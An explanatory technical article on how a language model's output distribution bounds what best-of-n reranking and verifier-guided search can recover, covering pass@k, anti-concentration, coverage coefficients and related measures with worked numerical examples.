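# How a base model's output distribution limits what reranking and guided search can recover

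## What do reranking and guided search do with a model's outputs?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It normally picks a continuation at random according to those probabilities, so it can give different answers to the same question, some better than others. Reranking and guided search take advantage of this variation by using a scorer, a second procedure that evaluates answers. In reranking, the model writes many complete answers and the scorer selects one. In guided search, the scorer evaluates unfinished answers, and the scores determine which ones the model continues. Both methods leave the model unchanged and use extra computation while it is running, so the literature calls them "test-time" or "inference-time" scaling.

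In both reranking and guided search, a scorer can only select from what the model generates. The gains from either method therefore depend on how much probability the model already puts on good answers, which researchers call coverage.

### From tokens to a probability for every answer

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so every probability is positive and they sum to 1. The sampling program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the program draws a special end marker. Greedy decoding always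 takes the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time and there are no alternatives to rerank.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) set out in their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(end marker | everything before it)

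A model given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" might always calculate 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, then add the results. The correct values are 340, 68 and 408. We can treat each value as a single token and the text around them as certain. If the model writes 340 with probability 0.5, then 68 with probability 0.8, then 408 with probability 0.75, the complete answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3. The same multiplication gives the probability of any other string of tokens, including an answer that starts with "17 × 20 = 320" and strings that nobody will ever see the model produce.

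For some language models, these probabilities add up to less than 1, because the model might go on writing forever. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022), Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe a toy model with two letters, *a* and *b*, in which the end marker can never follow a *b*. Finite strings get only a third of its probability, and endless ones get the rest. They also prove that this cannot happen with Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. For a fixed prompt, a Transformer therefore defines a proper probability distribution over finite answers, called its output distribution.

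Much of the literature borrows the word "policy" from reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), a policy maps any text so far to a distribution over the next token. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), it maps a prompt to a distribution over whole answers. The product above converts a next-token policy into a whole-answer policy.

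### Rewards, scorers and the two procedures

The reward is the true quality of an answer. In the multiplication example, it is 1 if the answer ends in 408 and 0 otherwise, and the success probability *p*, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, is 0.3. Only one string is correct in this example, but usually many are, with different wordings and solution methods, and *p* is the sum of their probabilities. The sum matters because any single long string is very improbable. A string of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

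Rewards can also have more than two levels. To favor models that reach the solution quickly, Setlur and colleagues give each token a reward of 0 until the text contains the correct solution and 1 from then on, up to a fixed budget. With a budget of 100 tokens, an answer that reaches the correct solution, 408, on its 40th token earns 61, and one that reaches it on its 80th earns 21. With graded rewards, we can ask how likely a sample is to reach a given reward level. Anti-concentration, a condition on the base model in their theory, puts a requirement on this probability.

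The true reward is often unknown when someone needs the answer, so a scorer stands in for it. The scorer may be an exact checker such as a calculator, a verifier trained to recognize correct solutions, or a reward model trained on human preferences. Huang and colleagues use separate notation for the true reward and the imperfect reward model. Welleck and colleagues treat even the reward as a proxy for what the user finds acceptable, and the scorer as a proxy for the reward. Scorers make errors, sometimes badly enough that extra samples make the results worse.

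Best-of-*n* is the simplest form of reranking. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the procedure draws *n* independent answers from the model, scores each with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. If four draws on the multiplication problem end in 388, 408, 398 and 388, and a calculator is the scorer, best-of-4 returns 408.

Guided search acts earlier, while answers are still unfinished. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) names two standard versions, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which both extend and prune partial answers based on intermediate checks. Beam search keeps a few of the best-scoring partial answers, extends each by a step, and drops the weakest. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial answers and uses the results from explored branches to choose which one to extend next. The scorer in guided search is a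 process verifier, meaning one that can judge unfinished answers.

On the multiplication problem, the model could write four first lines, the process verifier could discard any wrong ones, and the model could then write four endings to a correct one. At least one first line is right with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Given a right first line, each ending succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so at least one of the four succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%. The overall chance of finding a correct answer is therefore about 91%. Four complete answers take roughly the same amount of writing but include a correct one only 76% of the time. The comparison favors guided search because it assumes that the process verifier makes no mistakes and that the problem splits neatly in half.

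*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) describes a more elaborate guided search, which estimates how high the rewards reachable from each intermediate state are likely to be and draws more samples from the promising states. The paper reports higher rewards than best-of-*n* for the same computation. But the search still chooses among continuations that the model proposes, so if the model almost never writes 340, the search will rarely have a correct first line to keep.

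### Nothing good drawn, or nothing good chosen

*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) distinguishes generation, which determines the available solutions, from verification, which determines which one the system returns. If the four draws end in 388, 398, 388 and 388, no scorer can select the correct answer, 408. This is a drawing failure, which more samples or a better model can fix. If 408 is among the four but the scorer ranks 398 above it, that is a choosing failure, which calls for a better scorer.

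Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested a version of OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems, drawing 100 samples for each. At least one sample passed the unit tests on 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the model's highest average log-probability per token gave a passing program on only 44.5%. The model therefore produced no passing sample for 22.5% of the problems, and for another 33% it produced one but this method chose a sample that failed.

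A stronger selector has recently produced quite different results. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, drew 16 answers per problem and ran a knockout tournament among them, with several language-model judges voting on each match. They sorted the problems by outcome, and the table gives the percentage in each category for problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), multiple-choice questions from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark (HLE), and a task that asks for a legal chess move.

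| Task and model | Correct answer returned | No correct answer drawn | Correct answer drawn, not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, GPT-5.2 | 41.9 | 57.0 | 1.1 |
| HMMT, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 59.1 | 34.4 | 6.5 |
| HLE, GPT-5.2 | 15.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| HLE, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 52.0 | 34.3 | 13.7 |
| Legal chess move, GPT-5.2 | 72.3 | 19.0 | 8.7 |

Drawing failures are the most common type in every row. On HLE, GPT-5.2 missed the right answer in all 16 draws on 72% of the questions. These questions are multiple-choice, and with five options, 16 random guesses would include the right letter 97% of the time. The model's draws included it far less often because its distribution on the missed questions was concentrated on wrong letters.

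The balance between the two failures depends on the task, the scorer and the number of draws, so neither set of figures applies generally. More draws also do not always eliminate drawing failures. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) found that 57% of the tasks in their selection from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench still had no correct candidate after 500 attempts per task.

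### The chance of at least one success

The size of the drawing problem follows from *p* and the number of draws. One draw fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the draws are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *n* = 100 the formula gives:

| Success probability *p* | Chance of at least one success in 100 draws |
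|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.997% |
| 0.01 | 63.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% |

In the first case a correct answer is almost certain. In the second the odds are somewhat better than even. In the third, 100 draws will almost certainly fail, and an even chance of one success would take about 693,000. As a rule of thumb, *n* draws are useful once *p* is around 1/*n* or higher. Far below that, the chance of success is close to *n* × *p*, so doubling *n* only doubles a tiny probability. This arithmetic underlies a remark in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) that once the easy problems are solved, each further problem solved by independent sampling often takes exponentially more computation.

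Pass@*k* is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) writes it as the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ over the problems, each with its own *p*. Because one correct sample is enough, pass@*k* measures only the drawing of samples, and it equals the accuracy of best-of-*k* with a perfect scorer.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds, has to be calculated for each problem before averaging across problems. Chen and colleagues show three example problems on which a single Codex sample succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the probability of at least one success is nearly 100%, 84% and 5% respectively, so the average pass@10 is 63%. Averaging the single-sample probabilities first, to 0.358, and calculating pass@10 from that would wrongly give 99%.

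There is a subtler trap within a single problem, where *p* itself is unknown and has to come from samples. Chen and colleagues warn that plugging a measured success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. They instead draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct one. With 200 samples and a single success among them, the estimate of pass@100 is exactly one half, since half of all groups of 100 include the lucky sample.

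The gap between two models can shrink when each gets many attempts at a task. Galanti and colleagues compared the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. The larger model led by 8.7 percentage points on a single attempt, but by only 1.4 points in the share of tasks solved at least once in 50 attempts.

### Why "zero probability" is rarely literal

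Softmax outputs are always positive, so, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, every finite answer that the generation rules permit has some probability, even on a problem where every sample fails. Many correct answers are nevertheless so improbable that no realistic number of samples will include them. In practice, sampling is likely to find a correct answer only if its probability *p* is large enough for the sampling budget.

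Samples alone cannot determine how small *p* is. A hundred failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any *p* from 0 to about 3%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), which deals with behavior that is rare across many inputs, notes that when a probability is far below 1/*n*, *n* samples are not enough to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The difference is immaterial for best-of-100, but it could matter a good deal for a method that changes the probabilities.

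True zeros do arise when the sampling program discards unlikely tokens, which is commonly done to improve the text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) describe the usual rules in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*. Top-*k* sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-*p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total (this *p* is not the success probability). After the words "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Top-*p* sampling with a total of 0.95 therefore keeps only "is" and sets the probability of every other token to zero, including "was", which is also a good continuation. No number of samples at that setting can produce an answer that needs a discarded token. Chen and colleagues, Galanti and colleagues, and Zhou all sampled with top-*p* at 0.95.

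Temperature also reshapes the distribution. The sampling program divides the logits by this number before applying the softmax, and higher values spread probability more evenly over the tokens. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A model's success probability therefore depends on its sampling settings.

### What papers mean by "base model"

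In everyday usage, a base model is one trained only to predict text, but in work on reranking and search the term usually means whatever model supplies the samples. Huang and colleagues explicitly allow their base policy to have gone through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The "base LLMs" in Setlur and colleagues' main experiments are Llama 3.1 and 3.2 instruct models, already trained to follow instructions, which the researchers then fine-tuned on MATH, the mathematics benchmark they also used for testing. In Wu and colleagues' main comparison, the base model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the output of a much stronger reasoning model. High success probabilities in such experiments are partly due to this earlier training, so they are poor evidence of what a purely pretrained model would produce.

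## What counts as enough probability on good answers to one prompt?

When answers are either right or wrong, the success probability *p* determines how likely a given number of samples is to include a right one. A single probability isn't enough for graded rewards, because a model's answers may often earn a modest reward but rarely a high one. The curve S(*t*) describes the full distribution of rewards by giving the probability that one sampled answer earns at least *t*. It equals 1 at the lowest possible reward and never increases as *t* rises. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the curve has a single step down, and S(1) = *p*.

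The arithmetic of repeated draws is the same with S(*t*) in place of *p*, so *n* samples are useful once S(*t*) is around 1/*n* or higher. How much probability is enough therefore depends on the reward someone wants and the number of samples they can draw. To prove general results, theorists need a rule for choosing *t*. Setlur and colleagues choose it relative to the model's average reward, in a condition they call anti-concentration.

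### A reward that counts the tokens left over

Their theory uses the token-budget reward, which gives one point for each token from the solution onward. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write it as a formula. If the budget is *H* tokens and the correct solution first appears at token *T*, then

reward = *H* − *T* + 1 if *T* ≤ *H*, and 0 otherwise.

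A simpler scheme would stop once a solution is found and give a fixed reward, but Wachi and colleagues point out that the average reward would then depend only on the probability of success, not on speed.

Suppose the budget is 100 tokens. Half of a model's samples never reach the solution and score 0. A quarter reach it at token 61 and score 40, and a quarter reach it at token 21 and score 80. S(*t*) is then 0.5 for *t* from 1 to 40, 0.25 from 41 to 80, and 0 above that. The mean reward is ¼ × 40 + ¼ × 80 = 30.

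The success probability in this example is 0.5. If every correct sample reached the solution at token 21, the mean would rise to 40 but the success probability would not change. The mean can therefore rise because correct samples reach the solution sooner or because more samples are correct.

### The anti-concentration condition

For a prompt *x* and a number ε, Setlur and colleagues define

c(ε) = the probability that *r* ≥ μ + σ√ε

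where *r* is the reward of one sample from the base model, μ is the mean reward of its samples on that prompt, and σ is their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The number ε sets how far above the mean a sample has to score. In terms of the curve, c(ε) is the height of S at one particular point, *t* = μ + σ√ε.

In the example, the squared distances from the mean of 30 are 900, 100 and 2,500. Their weighted average is ½ × 900 + ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 2,500 = 1,100, so σ is about 33. With ε = 0.5, the threshold is 30 + 33.2 × 0.707, or about 53.5. Only the samples that score 80 reach it, so c = 0.25. If ε is at most about 0.09, the threshold is at most 40, so samples that score 40 also count and c = 0.5. If ε is above about 2.27, the threshold exceeds 80 and c = 0.

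A base model is "c-anti-concentrated" if this probability is at least c on every prompt, so the worst prompt determines the largest c for the whole collection. The name comes from probability theory, where anti-concentration results limit how tightly a random quantity can cluster around one value. Setlur and colleagues trace the idea to a 1945 paper by Paul Erdős.

Two reference points help interpret a value of c. If rewards followed a bell curve, 24% of samples would lie beyond the threshold at ε = 0.5, so an unremarkable spread of rewards gives a value near 0.25. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far above a mean, implies that c(ε) cannot exceed 1/(1 + ε) as long as the rewards vary at all. At ε = 0.5, this limit is two thirds.

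### Why the margin is σ√ε

The margin is based on how much better a new policy could do on this prompt without moving far from the base model. Setlur and colleagues measure the distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The calculation divides each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the base model, subtracts 1, and squares the result. The divergence is the average of these squares over the base model's samples. It is 0 when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy favors answers the base model rarely gives.

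The best policy is the one with the highest mean reward among all policies whose divergence, averaged over prompts, is at most some limit κ. The ε for each prompt is this policy's divergence on that prompt. It is largest where the rewards vary most, since there is more to gain there. For example, suppose two equally common prompts both have a mean reward of 30, but their standard deviations are 10 and 30. If κ = 0.5, the best policy has a divergence of 0.1 on the first prompt and 0.9 on the second, which gives margins of about 3 and 28.

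An appendix to the paper proves that the highest mean reward within a distance ε of the base model is exactly μ + σ√ε, under a side condition. In the example with rewards of 0, 40 and 80, the best policy at distance 0.5 multiplies the probability of each answer by 1 + √ε × (*r* − μ)/σ. The multipliers are about 0.36, 1.21 and 2.07, which change the shares of the three rewards from 50%, 25% and 25% to about 18%, 30% and 52%. The new mean is 53.5, the same as the threshold.

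The threshold is the average reward of the best policy within reach, and c is the chance that a single sample from the unchanged base model earns at least that reward, which is one in four in the example.

The gain reaches σ√ε only when ε is at most σ²/μ², a condition Wachi and colleagues write as √ε × μ ≤ σ. In the example, the limit is 1,100/900, or about 1.22. At this limit, the formula multiplies the probability of answers that score 0 by exactly 0. Beyond it, the formula would give those answers a negative probability, so the best policy has to change in some other way and gains less than σ√ε.

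### What a longer token budget does to c

The value of c depends on the budget because the reward does. Suppose the example model still reaches the solution at token 21 in a quarter of samples, at token 61 in another quarter, and never in the rest. With ε fixed at 0.5, c is 0.25 for budgets of 50 and 100 tokens, and 0.5 for budgets of 184 tokens or more. With a budget of 1,000, the correct samples score 940 and 980, a difference that hardly matters compared with the gap between success and failure. The graded reward then behaves much like a right-or-wrong one, and c equals the success probability.

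Wachi and colleagues analyze the general case for prompts that the model would eventually solve if it kept writing. They divide the budget by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a solution and call the result the relative budget. When the relative budget is far below 1, c shrinks in proportion to the chance that the model finishes within the budget. When it is around 1 or higher, c stays above a fixed positive value if ε is small enough. The side condition is part of the reason ε must be small. With a very large budget, nearly every sample succeeds, so the mean approaches *H* while the spread stays limited, and the largest permitted ε shrinks toward 0.

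Setlur and colleagues prove a related result about longer budgets. Suppose a better policy reaches the solution within a short budget and makes no answer more than 1/c times as probable as the base model does. Given a longer budget, the policy can write what it would have written within the short one and then continue exactly as the base model would. The probability ratios do not grow because the continuation matches the base model, and each extra token adds another point because the solution has already been reached.

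### Heterogeneity

The standard deviation in the formula is closely related to a second property, heterogeneity, which is how much the reward varies between the answers a model samples for one prompt. Setlur and colleagues define it as a sum over token positions. At each position, they compute the expected final reward after each possible next token, take the variance of these expected rewards under the model's next-token probabilities, and average that variance over the texts the model might have written so far.

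An expected final reward depends on which policy writes the rest of the answer. If the same model continues, the sum equals the ordinary variance of the reward, σ², as an appendix proves. The definition in the main text instead uses an "expert" policy, the better policy that training tries to match. The two versions can differ for a base model. For example, a model might start with method A or method B, with probability 0.5 each, and then finish correctly 90% of the time after A and 50% after B.

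| Who finishes the answer | Variance from the choice of method | Variance from the finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| An expert that always succeeds | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The first row matches the ordinary variance for a success probability of 0.7, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In the second row, the choice of method adds nothing to the variance because the expert would succeed after either method. The result about the best policy within reach requires the ordinary variance, and Wachi and colleagues use it directly in their restatement of anti-concentration.

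Heterogeneity is variation in reward, so ten differently worded solutions that all reach the answer at token 21 add nothing to it. Its value also depends on whether failed samples are included. In the running example, the standard deviation is 33 over all samples but 20 over the correct ones, half of which score 40 and half 80. Wachi and colleagues include only correct answers when they discuss training by imitation, so heterogeneity figures from different analyses may not be comparable.

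A model can have high heterogeneity and a low c. For example, suppose one model scores 0 or 20 with equal probability, and another scores 0 in 99% of samples and 100 in the other 1%. Their standard deviations are almost the same, 10 and 9.95, but at ε = 0.5 the first has c = 0.5 and the second has c = 0.01. The second model's variance is high because its rare reward is so large, but c depends on how often high rewards occur. In ten samples, the first model would almost certainly beat its own average at least once, while the second would have only about a 10% chance of doing so.

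### What the condition means for right-or-wrong answers

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The threshold is therefore

*p* + √(ε*p*(1 − *p*)).

As long as the threshold is above 0 and no higher than 1, exactly the correct answers reach it, and c = *p*. The threshold stays at or below 1 when √(ε*p*(1 − *p*)) ≤ 1 − *p*. Squaring both sides and dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) gives

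ε ≤ (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The right-hand side also equals the χ² divergence between the base model and a policy that gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model does. This policy multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1/*p* and that of each wrong answer by 0. Its χ² divergence from the base model is therefore *p* × (1/*p* − 1)² + (1 − *p*) × 1, which simplifies to (1 − *p*)/*p*. The policy is already always right, so moving further from the base model can't make it more accurate. The side condition sets the same limit, since σ²/μ² is also (1 − *p*)/*p* here.

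For right-or-wrong answers, anti-concentration is a minimum success probability. A model is 0.1-anti-concentrated if it answers every prompt correctly at least 10% of the time. One prompt with a success probability of one in a million brings c down to one in a million for the whole collection, however well the model does on the other prompts.

The limit on ε matters when someone calculates c with the same ε for every prompt. At *p* = 0.9, the policy that is always right is only about 0.11 away. With ε = 0.5, the threshold would be about 1.11, which no answer can reach, and c would be 0 on a prompt that the model nearly always gets right. The original definition avoids this by setting ε separately for each prompt.

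### When every sample earns the same reward

The formula gives c = 1 whenever the rewards do not vary, even if every answer is wrong. If σ = 0, the margin vanishes and the threshold equals the mean, so every sample reaches it. The same happens when a model always solves the problem at the same token. As a result, c rises from 0.000001 to 1 when a prompt's success probability falls from one in a million to exactly 0.

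Setlur and colleagues remark that a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt does not satisfy the condition, but their formula implies that it does. Replacing "at least" with "more than" would give c = 0 in these cases and match the remark, but then a model that is always right and has nothing left to gain would also fail the condition.

The February 2025 revision of the preprint gives the formula with "at least", and Wachi and colleagues kept the "at least" when they restated the definition a year later. In the version that Setlur and colleagues published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, the abstract describes the condition only in words, as a "non-sharp distribution over rewards", which fits the remark better than the formula does.

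Other assumptions exclude the all-wrong case from the proofs. In an appendix, Setlur and colleagues assume that the mean reward is above 0 on every prompt, and Wachi and colleagues leave out prompts that the model cannot solve. These assumptions, not the anti-concentration formula, guarantee that the model sometimes succeeds. The problem can return when researchers estimate c from samples. If a hundred samples are all wrong, the measured standard deviation is 0 and the formula gives the prompt a perfect score, even though it may be the hardest in the set.

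The model that is always right has c = 1 because no nearby policy does better, so every sample already matches the best nearby policy. The condition measures how often the base model's own samples show the improvement available nearby, not how good the model is. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves c unchanged for a given ε. A model that scores 0 or 1 out of 100 with equal probability has c = 0.5 at ε = 0.5, and so does one that scores 99 or 100 with equal probability.

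With partial credit, c can be high even when the model never solves the problem. Suppose the reward is how many of ten unit tests a program passes, and a model passes two tests in half its samples and four in the other half. The mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1, and the threshold at ε = 0.5 is about 3.7, so c is again 0.5. But S(10) = 0, so best-of-*n* would never return a working program. This cannot happen with the token-budget reward, because any reward above 0 means that the answer is correct.

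A user with a particular goal therefore learns more from the value of S at that reward. Anti-concentration is useful to theorists because it guarantees that samples worth learning from are common enough. Setlur and colleagues use it in a theorem about learning from a scorer, where the bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to 1/c.

### The coverage coefficient

A third approach names a better policy and asks how much more probability it gives to its answers than the base model does. Huang and colleagues define two versions of this coverage coefficient for a single prompt. Both start from the ratio

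(probability of the answer under the better policy) / (probability under the base model).

The average version is the mean of this ratio over answers that the better policy samples. The worst-case version is the largest ratio for any answer. Low values are good, and both equal 1 when the two policies are the same.

The policy "base model given success" gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, so every correct answer has the same ratio, 1/*p*, which is therefore both the average and the maximum. If the success probability *p* is 0.01, the coefficient is 100, which is also the average number of draws needed to get one correct answer.

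The two versions usually differ for other policies. The table compares four policies for the running example, in which the base model scores 0, 40 and 80 with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%.

| Policy | Mean reward | Average coefficient | Worst-case coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Best policy at distance ε = 0.5 | 53.5 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| Only correct answers | 60 | 2 | 2 |
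| Only answers that score 80 | 80 | 4 | 4 |

The last row shows how the coefficient relates to anti-concentration. If a policy keeps only the answers above the threshold and rescales their probabilities, each one becomes 1/c times as probable, which is four times in this example. Setlur and colleagues use this construction in their proof. They consider it restrictive to assume, as earlier theory typically did, that the coefficient is bounded for some unknown better policy. Anti-concentration lets them build a policy that does at least as well as the best one within reach, with a worst-case coefficient of at most 1/c.

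The worst-case coefficient *M*, the better policy's largest ratio, is the average number of base-model draws that rejection sampling needs for each answer it keeps. Rejection sampling draws an answer from the base model, keeps it with probability equal to its ratio divided by *M*, and otherwise tries again. The answers it keeps follow the better policy's distribution exactly.

The average coefficient is less sensitive to rare answers. Suppose a better policy behaves like the base model except that, in 0.1% of cases, it gives answers to which the base model assigns a total probability of one in a million. The worst-case coefficient is 1,000, but the average is about 2. Imitating the policy exactly would take 1,000 draws from the base model per answer, while a program that ignored the rare answers would need about one draw and be wrong in only one case in a thousand. Huang and colleagues note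 that a softmax policy can have an exponentially large worst-case coefficient while its average coefficient stays small.

Both coefficients are defined only relative to a chosen better policy. A policy that always writes one particular long solution, word for word, has a very large coefficient even if the base model solves the problem in 30% of its samples using other wordings. For right-or-wrong rewards, the natural choice is the base model conditioned on success, because no policy that gives only correct answers has a lower coefficient of either kind.

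The average coefficient, C, is also tied to the χ² divergence, but papers scale the divergence differently. Setlur and colleagues and Wachi and colleagues define it as C − 1, while Huang and colleagues include a factor of one half, which makes it (C − 1)/2. The best policy in the table at distance 0.5, with C = 1.5, is therefore at distance 0.25 by Huang and colleagues' definition. If the 0.5 were on their scale instead, the average coefficient could be as high as 2, and the threshold in the running example would rise from 53.5 to about 63.2.

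## How is coverage described over many prompts?

The coverage coefficient describes a single prompt, but a benchmark contains many, each with its own success probability *p*. Researchers have proposed four ways to summarize coverage across prompts: Cover@τ, the coverage profile, the likelihood quantile and effective support. When answers are either right or wrong, all four describe how *p* is distributed across the prompts.

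Ten problems are enough to show the connections. Suppose a model's success probabilities are

0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0 and 0.

Their average, 0.281, is pass@1.

### Cover@τ

The most direct summary is the share of problems whose success probability *p* is at least some threshold τ, which *BEYOND PASS@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) calls Cover@τ. In the example, four of the ten problems have *p* ≥ 0.2, so Cover@0.2 is 0.4. Two problems meet a threshold of 0.8, and eight meet a threshold of 0.001. The remaining two have *p* = 0, so they don't meet any positive threshold.

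Dragoi and colleagues introduced the measure because a high pass@*k* can come from guessing. The test set for one of their probability tasks has only 30 different answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, the untrained model in their comparison solved every problem. A model that guessed evenly among 30 answers would have *p* = 1/30 on each problem. It would find the right answer within 100 draws 97% of the time, but its Cover@0.2 would be 0.

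### Pass@k as an average of Cover@τ

Pass@*k* follows from the Cover@τ curve. Picture each sample as a random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that counts as correct if it is no larger than *p*. At least one of *k* samples is then correct exactly when the smallest of the *k* numbers is no larger than *p*. If the smallest number is τ, the model solves the problems with *p* ≥ τ, and their share is Cover@τ. Averaging over the possible values of τ gives

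pass@*k* = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ × Cover@τ dτ,

where *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ is the probability density of the smallest of *k* such numbers. Dragoi and colleagues prove the same formula with calculus.

For *k* = 1 every threshold has the same weight, so pass@1 is simply the area under the Cover@τ curve. For larger *k* the weight moves toward small thresholds:

| Threshold τ | Weight for *k* = 1 | Weight for *k* = 100 | Cover@τ in the example |
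|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.539 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.366 | 0.6 |
| Above 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.4 or less |

Multiplying the weights for *k* = 100 by the last column and adding the results gives a pass@100 of 0.673. This figure is almost the same whether the model solves its easier problems 20% or 90% of the time.

If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@*k* is at least as high for every *k*. But a model can have pass@*k* at least as high for every *k* and still have lower Cover@τ at some thresholds, as an example from Dragoi and colleagues shows. Model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, and A has the higher pass@*k* for every larger *k*. B has the higher Cover@τ at any threshold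 above 0.5, which matters to someone who can only draw one answer and needs it to be reliable.

### The coverage profile

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same probability ratio as the coverage coefficient. For a random prompt and an answer sampled from a comparison policy, the ratio is the answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the base model. The coverage profile at *N* is the probability that this ratio is at least *N*, so lower values mean better coverage. A few enormous ratios can dominate the coefficient because it is an average, whereas the profile measures only how often the ratio reaches *N*.

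The comparison policy is usually the distribution that produced the training data. If it is instead the base model given success, the profile depends only on each prompt's success probability *p*. The ratio is then 1/*p* for every correct answer, so the coverage profile at *N* is the share of prompts with 1/*p* ≥ *N*, or equivalently *p* ≤ 1/*N*. This comparison policy does not exist for prompts with *p* = 0, so they need a convention, and it makes sense to count them as uncovered at every *N*.

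| Samples *N* | Cover@τ at τ = 1/*N* | Coverage profile at *N* | Pass@*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.538 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.673 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.763 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.800 |

Cover@τ and the profile add up to more than 1 in the first three rows because both include problems with *p* exactly equal to 1/*N*. Several proofs in *The Coverage Principle* use "more than *N*" instead of "at least *N*", which makes the two always add up to 1.

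Chen, Huang and colleagues propose the profile partly because the usual training loss, cross-entropy, can improve while coverage gets worse. They trained a small Transformer to find paths through graphs. The training data followed one rule for choosing among valid paths in 90% of the problems and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The model could not learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart. Its coverage was best partway through training, when it had learned both rules about equally well, and then got worse as the model came to favor the common rule.

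An idealized calculation shows why. If the model splits its probability evenly between the two paths, every training answer has probability 0.5 and the ratio is always 2. With a 90–10 split, the cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, but the ratio on the rarer problems rises to 10. The coverage profile at *N* = 5 rises from 0 to 0.1, and the chance of drawing the right path in five attempts falls from 97% to 94%.

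### How far best-of-N falls short

An appendix to *The Coverage Principle* bounds the shortfall of best-of-*N*, meaning the gap between its average reward and that of the comparison policy. The result assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the *N* draws are independent, and that the scorer ranks answers by their true reward. If the coverage profile at some *M* is at most one half, and *N* is at least 2*M* × ln(1/ε), then

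shortfall ≤ (coverage profile at *M*) + ε.

Suppose the comparison policy for the ten problems is always right. With *N* = 100 and *M* = 11, the profile is 0.4 and ε can be as low as 0.011, so the shortfall is at most 0.411. The actual shortfall is 1 − 0.673 = 0.327.

Chen, Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the shortfall. For any base model, comparison policy and *N* of at least 2, some right-or-wrong reward makes the shortfall at least half the coverage profile at 2*N*. Their proof rewards only answers that the comparison policy makes at least 2*N* times as probable as the base model does. *N* draws from the base model then produce a rewarded answer at most half as often as a single draw from the comparison policy does.

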